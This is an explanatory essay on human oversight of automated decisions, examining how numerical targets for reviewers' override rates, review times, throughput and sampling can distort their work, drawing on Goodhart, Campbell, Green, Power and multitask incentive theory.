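# What happens when human oversight of automated decisions is managed by numerical targets

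## What reviewers of automated decisions do and how their work is counted

In human oversight of automated decisions, a person called the reviewer checks what a computer system has decided or recommended, before or after the decision takes effect. Public agencies, insurers, banks and hospitals use such systems to settle benefit claims, screen job applicants, flag suspicious payments and read scans. Some systems learn from data, while others apply fixed rules written by a programmer. A reviewer who departs from the system's recommendation is said to override it.

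An organisation with many reviewers usually checks whether they are doing the job by measuring how often they disagree with the system, how long they take and how many cases they clear. Sometimes managers also set targets for these figures. A figure that was good evidence of careful work may become poor evidence once reviewers have to reach it.

### A clinician and a recommended refusal

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, planned a model called WISeR for 2026 to 2031. The model brings artificial intelligence into prior authorization, the step at which an insurer approves or refuses a treatment before the patient receives it. CMS works with outside companies on services that it considers prone to fraud and waste. *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence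 in the Process* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians, reports CMS statements that licensed clinicians will make the final decisions. The College still warned of unintended consequences. In its payment rules for the model, CMS requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every "non-affirmation", a request the company is about to turn down.

Suppose the software recommends refusing a back operation because the file shows no earlier physiotherapy. A conscientious clinician reads the surgeon's notes in the file and compares them with the coverage rule. She may find a letter from another clinic showing that the patient did have physiotherapy, in which case she overrides the refusal. If she finds nothing, she confirms it. A hurried colleague may rubber-stamp the refusal, which means approving the software's output without examining the case. When the refusal is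 correct, both clinicians' reviews are recorded as the same confirmation.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives four conditions for reviewing automated decisions properly in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), taking them from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers must have a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's output, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role. A clinician who has a button to override the system but whose manager frowns on overrides lacks that authority.

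### Why laws require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Similar rules exist outside Europe. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Lawmakers hope to combine an algorithm's consistency with a person's attention to the individual case, and to have someone catch the algorithm's mistakes.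 Green found that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that reviewers achieve this.

Whether a decision meets a legal requirement for human involvement depends on whether a person took any real part in it. Under the UK's reformed rules, a decision counts as automated only if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", as quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of draft guidance from 2026. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a manager who weighs up one job candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Only the decision about the first candidate had meaningful human involvement. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently.

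The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality. The definition is sensible but hard to administer, because someone has to know which decisions were right.

### The four counts

Organisations mostly fall back on what their case-management software already stores. Four figures matter here:

- The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases reviewed.
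- Review time is the time between opening a case and closing it.
- Throughput is the number of cases a reviewer closes in an hour, a day or a month.
- Sampling is the number or share of cases that someone checks a second time.

Managers can turn each of these measures into a target. They can set a minimum override rate because they think a reviewer who never disagrees is not reading the cases, or a maximum because they think the system is usually right and reviewers should leave its decisions alone. They usually also set a minimum review time, an expected throughput, and a sampling quota.

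Review time per case and throughput nearly determine each other. A reviewer who closes 30 cases in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each. If a manager doubles the target to 60, the reviewer has eight minutes per case and cannot meet the target while obeying a rule that no case may close in under ten minutes. An organisation can easily have both rules, with the compliance department setting the minimum time and operations setting the target.

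Sampling differs from the other three because it can involve looking at the substance of a decision. In the version the EDPS discusses, a system decides alone and people inspect some of its output later. By then a wrong decision may already have done harm, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. The EDPS therefore wants representative samples, with more checking where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

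Counts are attractive mainly because they are cheap to collect. Software can record when a file opens and closes and which button the reviewer pressed, at almost no cost per case. To judge the quality of a review, somebody with comparable expertise has to read the file again, which can cost as much as the first review, and the second reader can be wrong too. Later events often don't show whether a decision was right either. A patient who is refused may appeal or may give up. If an officer keeps someone in detention for fear that he will abscond, nobody finds out whether he would have come back. Some tasks have no clear right answer, and for those the EDPS says that reviewers need criteria for what counts as a good decision.

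So managers can see quantity every hour but quality only now and then. Economists have formal models of jobs like this, in which the employer can measure only part of the work.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A small example shows how much an override rate can hide. A system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 40 are wrong. Without a reviewer, all 40 errors stand.

A careful reviewer overrides 50 decisions. The system was wrong in 30 of them, so she corrects 30 errors. It was right in the other 20, so she introduces 20 errors. She also misses 10 of the system's 40 original errors, so 30 errors remain after her review.

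A reviewer who picks 50 of the 1,000 decisions at random and reverses them will, on average, correct 2 errors, because 4% of the decisions are wrong. He will also turn 48 right decisions into wrong ones and leave 38 errors in place. That makes 86 errors, compared with 40 if he had reversed none. His override rate is 5%, the same as the other reviewer's.

In general, with E errors at the start, n overrides and c of those overrides correct, the number of errors afterwards is

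E − c + (n − c) = E + n − 2c.

Review therefore reduces errors only when c is more than half of n. Override precision, c/n, is the proportion of overrides that replaced a wrong decision with a right one. It is 60% for the careful reviewer and 4% for the random one.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors missed | Errors at the end | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
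| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Careful | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 5% |
| Random (on average) | 50 | 2 | 48 | 38 | 86 | 5% |
| Sparing but accurate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1% |

The last row shows that reviewers with different override rates can leave the same number of errors. A reviewer who overrides only 10 decisions, all correctly, leaves as many errors as the careful reviewer, whose override rate is five times as high. With an override rate of 5%, the final number of errors can range from 10, if the 50 overrides include all 40 mistakes, to 90, if they include none.

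Review time and throughput do little to distinguish the careful reviewer from the random one. Both have closed 1,000 cases, and the random reviewer can keep every file open for ten minutes without reading it. A second check of their decisions would tell them apart, given enough cases. In a random sample of 50 of each reviewer's cases, a checker who never errs would find, on average, 1.5 errors left by the careful reviewer and 4.3 left by the random one, and chance can hide a difference of that size.

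The example makes two important simplifications. It treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed cancer is far worse than a card payment that a bank holds up by mistake, a contrast the EDPS also draws. It also assumes that reviewers override purely at random, which hardly anyone does. A reviewer under pressure to produce disagreements would presumably pick the doubtful cases first and do better than chance, though arithmetic can't show how much better. In the WISeR case, the required review covers refusals, so an override turns a refusal into an approval, and a request that the software wrongly approves may never reach a clinician.

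### Where the worry about targets comes from

The best-known warning against targets of this kind began as a joke about monetary policy. Charles Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that soon after he joined the Bank of England in 1968, it asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported that the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since a stable relation would let it steer the money supply through interest rates alone.

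The controls ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation had broken down. In 1972 and 1973, broad money (cash plus bank deposits, including those that earn interest) grew far faster than the equation predicted. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of it to the rule change, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering better and better interest rates, until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. The equation for a narrower measure of money held up. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries in those years, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

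Goodhart made this observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in 1975. In the usual wording, which Takeda and Ueda quote, any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". For reviewers, the regularity is the relation between disagreeing with the system and having read the file. While nobody cares about the override rate, a reviewer has little reason to override a case unless she finds something wrong with it, but once her bonus depends on the rate, she has another reason to do so.

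Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to much the same view by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. His *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), republished in a journal as Campbell (1979), warns that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it should monitor. The work itself can then get worse, as well as the statistic. His examples include police forces that improved their rate of solved crimes by not recording complaints. The example most like a reviewer's work is an employment office. When the office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick and useless interviews. When it judged them by the number of people placed, they concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. Campbell took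 this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

The version most people now quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. Hood and Piotrowska's *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* traces the idea to Keith Hoskin's work from 1996. Strathern's is the catchiest of the three statements and the least guarded. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse and Campbell wrote of pressures, so both allow for a measure that loses only some of its value.

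A measure loses value as evidence once people are rewarded or punished by it, which is called the Goodhart effect. One cause is gaming, which means meeting a target in ways that do not serve its purpose. Hood and Piotrowska distinguish gaming from fabrication and give the example of a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, in which a factory with a target in tons produces a single enormous nail. This is gaming because the nail is real and no rule forbids it. They also point out that figures from before and after an incentive is introduced are not comparable, since any change may mix a real difference with a difference in reporting. If a firm's override rate rises from 2% to 5% in the month after it sets a 5% minimum, the rise alone is not evidence that anyone is reading more carefully.

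### Using a count to look, and using it to reward

The counts can still be useful. Campbell thought that school tests could be good indicators of achievement under ordinary teaching but lost that value when scores became the goal of teaching. The same test can therefore be informative in one school and misleading in another, depending on the consequences attached to its scores.

Diagnostic use means using a measure to decide where to look, with no reward or penalty attached to its value. For example, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell. In the example above, the careful and the random reviewer both agree with their system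 95% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would agree 96% of the time. High agreement can result from a good system, reviewers who don't read the files, automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's answer over one's own judgment), or orders from managers. In Poland, where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Someone has to read the files and talk to the staff to find the cause.

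When a measure becomes a target, the number recorded has consequences. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets prioritised the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

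The two uses can be hard to separate in practice. Earlier ICO advice, as the legal blog Data Protection Report summarises it, was that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers should also be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding the system. This is diagnostic use, and it does not rely on the agreement rate alone because it also considers evidence of assessment. But a reviewer who has seen colleagues flagged may well conclude that a few extra overrides each month would keep her off the list. She would then in effect be working to a minimum override rate, although nobody has set one.

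## Four views on whether to set numerical targets for reviewers

Some people want regulators to set and publish numerical targets, because reviewers may work to a number even when nobody has announced one. Others want managers to keep counting without attaching rewards or penalties to the results. People who study the design of targets blame gaming on bad measures and look for better ones. Critics of human oversight consider it a weak safeguard and object that any number makes it look stronger than it is.

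### Binding numbers

The main argument for binding numbers is that they are easier to enforce. An inspector who visits an insurer can't see whether a clinician thought about a file, but she can see that the clinician closed it after 11 seconds. If the law requires only "meaningful" review, the insurer can answer that the clinician is experienced and the case was easy, and the inspector has little evidence to rebut that. A rule that no refusal may close in under, say, four minutes would settle whether the insurer had complied. Similarly, European law limits lorry drivers' hours at the wheel, which a device in the cab records, instead of relying on inspectors to judge whether drivers are adequately rested.

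Without measurement, an employer may not know that its staff are rubber-stamping. Most of the employers whose recruitment tools the ICO examined thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice the tools were deciding alone. In one of its case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager trained to review every score only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The investigation covered over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Its findings are good evidence that rubber-stamping goes unnoticed, but not that a numerical target would prevent it, since a manager required to spend at least four minutes on each file could leave the red files open while reading the green ones.

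Supporters can add that most reviewers already have a target for how many cases to clear. On this argument, if a regulator sets no minimum review time, nothing offsets that target.

Two European regulators have come close to this position without adopting it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes "KPIs defined for oversight (e.g., error detection rate, override frequency)". KPIs are key performance indicators, the figures managers use to judge a unit. Another item reads "Operators are assigned a maximum workload quota for each shift", and a third has auditors sample decision logs at "a defined sample rate (e.g., 10% of the total)". The 10% is only an example, and the checklist sets no threshold for override rates or review times. The EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal test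 of compliance.

Unlike a throughput target, a maximum workload protects the reviewer's time, but only on average. A reviewer with a maximum of 40 cases in an eight-hour shift has 12 minutes for each, but she can spend two minutes on each of 30 cases and 42 minutes on each of the other ten. That may be a sensible way to divide the day, or it may repeat what happened with the red and green candidates.

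The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter of guidance, gives criteria instead of thresholds. These largely overlap with the EDPS's four conditions, but also call for suitable training and for a review before the decision takes effect. The ICO wants reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision, and says that ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient" because it would leave some decisions unchecked. The draft therefore implies that a person must review 100% of the significant decisions that an organisation wants to keep outside the rules on automated decisions. Sampling 10% of the logs can be an extra check on the reviewers but can't replace them. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and that code could still include a threshold.

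Some guidance comes close to setting a minimum override rate. Green reads documents from the ICO and from the EU's former working party of data protection regulators as warnings that a decision counts as automated when the reviewer agrees with the system too often. On his reading, the documents require reviewers to disagree routinely, without giving a number. The ICO's 2019 advice, as Data Protection Report summarises it, was milder, because it treated routine agreement as a problem only where reviewers could not show a genuine assessment. Under that advice, a reviewer who could show one could agree with a very accurate system all year.

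A minimum override rate also conflicts with another passage in the checklist. The EDPS writes that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly has a faulty design and should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks. If an agency sets a minimum of 10% and its reviewers meet it with only correct overrides, the system is wrong in at least one case in ten, which is a reason to withdraw it. This objection does not apply to minimum review times and caseload limits, so they look like the better candidates for a binding rule.

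### Counting without consequences

Campbell's warning about social indicators suggests a different remedy, which is to keep the indicator and remove the pressure that corrupts it. The American historian Jerry Muller develops this idea in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He criticises "metric fixation", the belief that standardised figures can replace experienced judgment and that organisations should motivate people by tying rewards and penalties to those figures. Muller thinks measurement works well when practitioners use it to examine their own work, and he cites a Michigan project in which intensive-care staff tracked infections from catheters and changed their routines. But he thinks rewards push professionals towards whatever the figure records and weaken the motives that made them careful.

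Suppose a claims reviewer overrides 0.2% of decisions while colleagues with similar files override 4%. Her supervisor notices the gap, reads 20 of her files and asks her about them. Her cases may have been easier than they looked, or she may have misunderstood a coverage rule or not been opening the attachments. The supervisor can find out which, as long as nothing depends on the override rate and the reviewer has no reason to disguise it. If her bonus depends on the rate, she can raise it with a handful of doubtful overrides, and the supervisor will have no reason to read her files.

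Some institutions have taken this view. The United States barred its tax authority from judging staff by enforcement results, and some radiology departments have stopped scoring colleagues' errors and discuss them instead. Data protection regulators support this view in part. The EDPS wants failures to lead to an inquiry into causes, "not scapegoating", and wants operators to be able to halt a whole system without fear of reprisal. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends logging overrides with the reasons for each one. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, a brochure from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject a system's output. These practices all produce figures, and whether the figures stay diagnostic depends on how managers use them. The EDPS also suggests reporting oversight metrics to management as performance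 indicators, which staff may reasonably expect to affect their appraisals.

Supporters of binding numbers can reply that diagnosis only helps an organisation that wants to find its own failures. Under the UK's rules, an employer that makes decisions without meaningful human involvement has to offer applicants safeguards, including a way to contest the result. An employer therefore gains by appearing to review every candidate and has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't. An outside inspector could check the override log instead, but the log would then have consequences for the employer, who would probably pass the pressure on to the staff. Muller's Michigan example only partly answers this objection, because the hospital staff wanted fewer infections, while an insurer may not want more approvals.

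### Better targets

In a 2006 paper on targets in the English health service, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found real improvement alongside gaming. David Manheim has set out steps for designing metrics that are harder to exploit. All three treat gaming largely as a design problem. In their view, gaming is no more an argument against targets than tax avoidance is an argument against tax. If reviewers can meet a target without doing the work, the designer should look for one that is harder to meet without doing it.

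In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a target for the override rate rewards reviewers for the number of overrides, n, whether or not they are correct. A better design might score each reviewer by the errors she removes minus the errors she introduces. If c is again the number of correct overrides, that score is c − (n − c), or 2c − n.

On this score, the careful reviewer and the sparing reviewer both get 10, the one who approves everything gets 0, and the random one averages −46. The score depends only on the overridden files, so a checker has to reread at most 50 of each reviewer's 1,000 cases.

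The score can also allow for some errors being worse than others. Let a be the harm that a correct override prevents and b the harm that a mistaken one causes. If p is the probability that the system is wrong about a case, the reviewer should override when pa is greater than (1 − p)b, that is, when

p > b / (a + b).

If wrongly refusing an operation is four times as bad as wrongly paying for one, a reviewer should override a refusal whenever she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Many of her overrides will then be mistaken, but her review will still do more good than harm.

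The design has its own weaknesses. It relies on a checker who knows the right answer. A reviewer who approves everything scores zero, which is higher than the score of someone who tries hard but is wrong slightly more often than right. Scores are comparable only between reviewers with similar files, because a reviewer whose system makes few errors has fewer to find than a colleague with a poor system.

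Planted cases avoid some of these problems because the organisation knows the answer in advance. The EDPS describes airport software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught or missed them. In its checklist, the EDPS suggests similar tests for reviewers of automated decisions, with a record of their accuracy and speed, provided that the tests harm neither the people affected nor the reviewers' performance. Planted cases come close to measuring what the organisation wants, which is for reviewers to notice mistakes. Scores on these tests could still become a bad target if reviewers learn what planted cases look like. Organisations also can't plant test cases for decisions that have no clear right answer.

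### Green's case against relying on reviewers

The first three positions all assume that properly managed reviewers could catch the system's errors. Green doubts this. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He examines whether research supports each of these approaches.

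Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade, because under the wording of many laws any nominal human involvement is enough. They may even encourage agencies to add a superficial reviewer. Discretion gives the reviewer real power, but according to Green people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, mostly to detain them. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

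Green finds that the policies never define "meaningful" review, though they suggest that reviewers should be free to override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes settings are already free to override it. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result do not reliably help people use it better, and can make them trust it more when it is wrong. Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

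Later evidence is consistent with this. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. It also cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were as likely to follow recommendations from a system that was not designed to reduce bias as from one that was. Employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

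Green sees two reasons to want officials to override an algorithm. They may not trust its predictions, or it may leave out something the decision should take into account. If people override badly and give too much weight to whatever the algorithm highlights, overrides solve neither problem, and he argues that the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Requiring human review lets the agency put off that choice, because the public hears that somebody is checking.

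Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, it raises the worries that the court said discretion would remove.

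Human review also shifts blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and sold such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who relied on it.

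He therefore proposes to put the burden on the agency before it adopts an algorithm. The agency would first have to write a public justification. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would prohibit altogether. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for the stakes involved:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
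|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The agency must also show that people and the algorithm can work together. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with laypeople, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with the practitioners who would use the system. The agency should adopt the system only if the experiments indicate that it will improve decisions and that people can do the oversight asked of them. It should then keep monitoring the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the justification. One model is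 a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green says little about numerical targets, but the implications of his argument are fairly clear. If most overrides are mistakes, a minimum override rate will add mistakes and also give the agency a reassuring statistic to show a court. Green wants agencies to track overrides, but he objects to treating the count as evidence that the safeguard works.

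Green's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that people usually override badly to the claim that review offers no protection. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, so some reviewers can do the job in some settings. He also calls it an open question how far better design could improve oversight, and mentions asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. His proposal is also most useful to an agency that has not yet bought its system, because an agency that already employs 200 reviewers still has to decide how many cases to give each of them.

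### Power on the comfort of audit

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, came to a similar suspicion by studying auditing. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argues that nobody can say precisely how much assurance an audit provides, and that this vagueness helped auditing to spread. Auditors rarely have the time or expertise to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing records that an auditor can check. When an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing and seldom question whether auditing can do what they expect of it.

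He describes two ways this goes wrong. In one, the organisation keeps its audit paperwork separate from its real work, so the audit reassures outsiders without changing how the work is done. In the other, the audit changes the work, and staff come to value whatever leaves a good record. For reviewers, an example of the first would be an insurer with a complete override log that no manager reads. An example of the second would be a clinician who spends her time writing reasons for overrides when she could be reading patients' notes.

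Power wrote about accountants and inspectors, not algorithms, and his argument does not depend on Green's evidence. Even if reviewers were able to catch errors, the numbers could still reassure people more than they should, because the inspector sees the log but never the file. The law firm DLA Piper similarly warns that in current projects, human review can become "an evidentiary label rather than a meaningful safeguard" when the person "in the loop" has little time, information or authority.

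Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that productivity targets can make this worse. He calls oversight that exists only in the workflow "procedural theater". In his own research, people who used systems that gave direct answers relied on them more over time and were then less able to notice even obvious errors. An agency's throughput could thus rise for months while its reviewers became less alert, and the figures would not show the decline. The essay only outlines these findings. Spatola is more hopeful than Green about the remedy. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, which is the kind of measure that designers of better targets are looking for.

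### Questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust professionals or employers, but a good deal is about questions that evidence could answer.

One question is whether the extra overrides that a minimum produces are real corrections. A reviewer's first few overrides may be excellent and the ones she adds to reach the target may be poor, so the added ones have to be assessed separately, not through the average precision of all her overrides. If most of the added ones are wrong, Green's objection holds even for reviewers who are good at their jobs.

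The same evidence also bears on setting a maximum override rate, which ought to improve decisions if people mostly override in error. Green does not recommend a maximum, and would rather remove either the algorithm or the need for the reviewer. But anyone who accepts his evidence has to explain why an agency shouldn't simply tell its reviewers to disagree less. The effect of a limit depends on whether it stops mistaken overrides or correct ones.

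The case for binding minimum review times depends on whether a reviewer given ten minutes reads more of the file than one given two, or just waits. Sampling quotas depend on second checkers finding errors that matter rather than agreeing with their colleagues out of habit. If the checkers miss most errors, a score like 2c − n becomes unreliable too, because someone has to be able to tell which overrides were right.

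The last question is whether the gains from a target exceed the distortions. Evidence of gaming does not settle this, because reviewers can game a target that still reduces errors. Suppose a minimum override rate leads to 30 extra overrides, of which 18 correct a mistake and 12 create one. Even if reviewers made some of those 12 only to meet the target, there are six fewer wrong decisions than before. But the organisation can no longer use its override rate to tell which reviewers are reading the files.

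## What incentive theory predicts when part of a reviewer's work is rewarded

A reviewer's time is limited, so rewarding one part of her work can take time away from the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced what became the standard economic model of this problem. The paper begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests did not cover. A model with only one task can't represent the critics' worry.

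### The multitask model

In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Her employer can't see the effort, but for some tasks sees a figure that rises with effort and also contains random error. The employer pays her a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of that figure. She puts effort into a task until the pay for a little more would only just make up for the extra effort.

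With a single task, a higher rate of reward brings more effort but makes the worker's pay depend more on luck. The best rate is therefore lower when the performance measure is noisy or the worker dislikes risk. If there is a second, unmeasured task, and time spent on either task makes time on the other more burdensome, a higher rate on the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer can protect a task by rewarding it or by cutting the reward for whatever competes with it, but only the second option is possible if nobody can measure the task.

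Let B₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and k the amount of unmeasured work that an extra unit of measured work displaces. When the employer wants some of both, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula makes the best rate positive only if

B₁ > kB₂.

If closing an extra case saves an insurer £20 but displaces checking worth £30, the insurer should pay reviewers nothing for closing cases, even if its count of closed cases is perfectly accurate. The formula actually gives a charge for each closed case, but zero is the practical rate because a reviewer could avoid the charge by leaving finished cases open.

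Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that offering no incentive is best in a more extreme case, that of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The proof needs three conditions: the builder finds an hour's work equally burdensome on either task, the job is worth nothing to the owner without the unmeasured part, and he will work some hours for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to spend all his time on finishing by the deadline, because each hour earns him more there. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he will follow the owner's wishes. By the same reasoning, an insurer that can count closed files but can't tell whether anyone read them should pay its reviewers a salary with no bonus for closing more files.

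Most organisations can measure the quality of reviews roughly, by rereading a sample of files. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström explains that when two essential tasks compete only for a worker's time, they must be rewarded at the same rate, or the worker will drop the one that pays less. Luck heavily affects quality scores based on a small sample, so the reward for quality has to be weak, and the reward for speed must be equally weak. This supports the principle in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that overriding an automated decision should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric.

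The employer can also split the job between workers. In the model, one worker should do the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak incentives. An insurer might pay clerks for each file they assemble and pay clinicians a salary to judge the files. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that speed and attention to detail may be inseparable, and they usually are within the clinician's job.

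### An eight-hour illustration

The following example uses invented numbers. A reviewer has eight hours to divide between an activity her employer counts, such as closing files, and checking the evidence, which it doesn't count. She spends e₁ hours on the first and e₂ on the second, and chooses them to maximise

(1 + b) ln e₁ + 3 ln e₂,

where b is the strength of the reward. The logarithms mean that each extra hour on an activity matters less to her than the one before. The 3 means that, without a reward, she cares three times as much about checking as about the counted activity.

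At the best split, an extra minute is worth the same on either part of the work, so (1 + b)/e₁ = 3/e₂. Since the hours add up to eight, e₁ = 8(1 + b)/(4 + b) and e₂ = 24/(4 + b).

| Reward b | Hours on the counted activity | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |

A reward of b = 2 doubles the counted activity and cuts checking by a third, but the employer's reports would show only the doubling. The reward might also persuade the reviewer to work longer. However, she now splits her time equally between the two activities, so she would need a 12-hour day to still do six hours of checking.

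Whether the employer is worse off depends on what it values. If its priorities match the reviewer's own, any reward makes the split of the reviewer's time worse. If it values the two activities equally, the reviewer was spending too long on checking, and b = 2 gives exactly the split it wants. A manager with a backlog may sincerely believe that the reviewer was spending too long on checking.

### Rewarding checks on an accurate system

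Paying for correct final decisions may not avoid the problem, because an accurate system gets most of them right without the reviewer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses Bastani and Cachon's result that, under certain payment schemes, the cost of sustaining a person's effort can grow rapidly as the AI improves.

The bonus needed to make checking worthwhile rises as the system becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a file at £1 and finds every error in the files she checks. If the system is wrong in 4% of cases, checking changes the outcome in one file out of 25, so she needs a bonus of at least £25 per correct decision. If the error rate falls to 0.4%, she needs at least £250. The employer pays that bonus on almost every file, including those she didn't check.

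A reviewer may therefore accept the system's answer even when she knows she would do better herself. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) show that she accepts it when the system's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus λ/(γ + β), where λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ the reward for a right decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. If she would be right 80% of the time and λ is a sixth of γ + β, she accepts the answers of any system that is right at least about 63% of the time.

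One experiment tested a way to discourage people from simply accepting an AI's advice. It gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with advice from an AI. One group earned 6p per correct answer. The other earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The second group simply accepted the advice on 13.0% of images, compared with 50.5% in the first group, but was slightly less accurate (63.2% compared with 64.3%). Many people in the second group chose to solve an image themselves and then submitted the AI's answer, at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% in the first group. Some of them must have honestly agreed with the AI, but several participants said they did this for the bonus.

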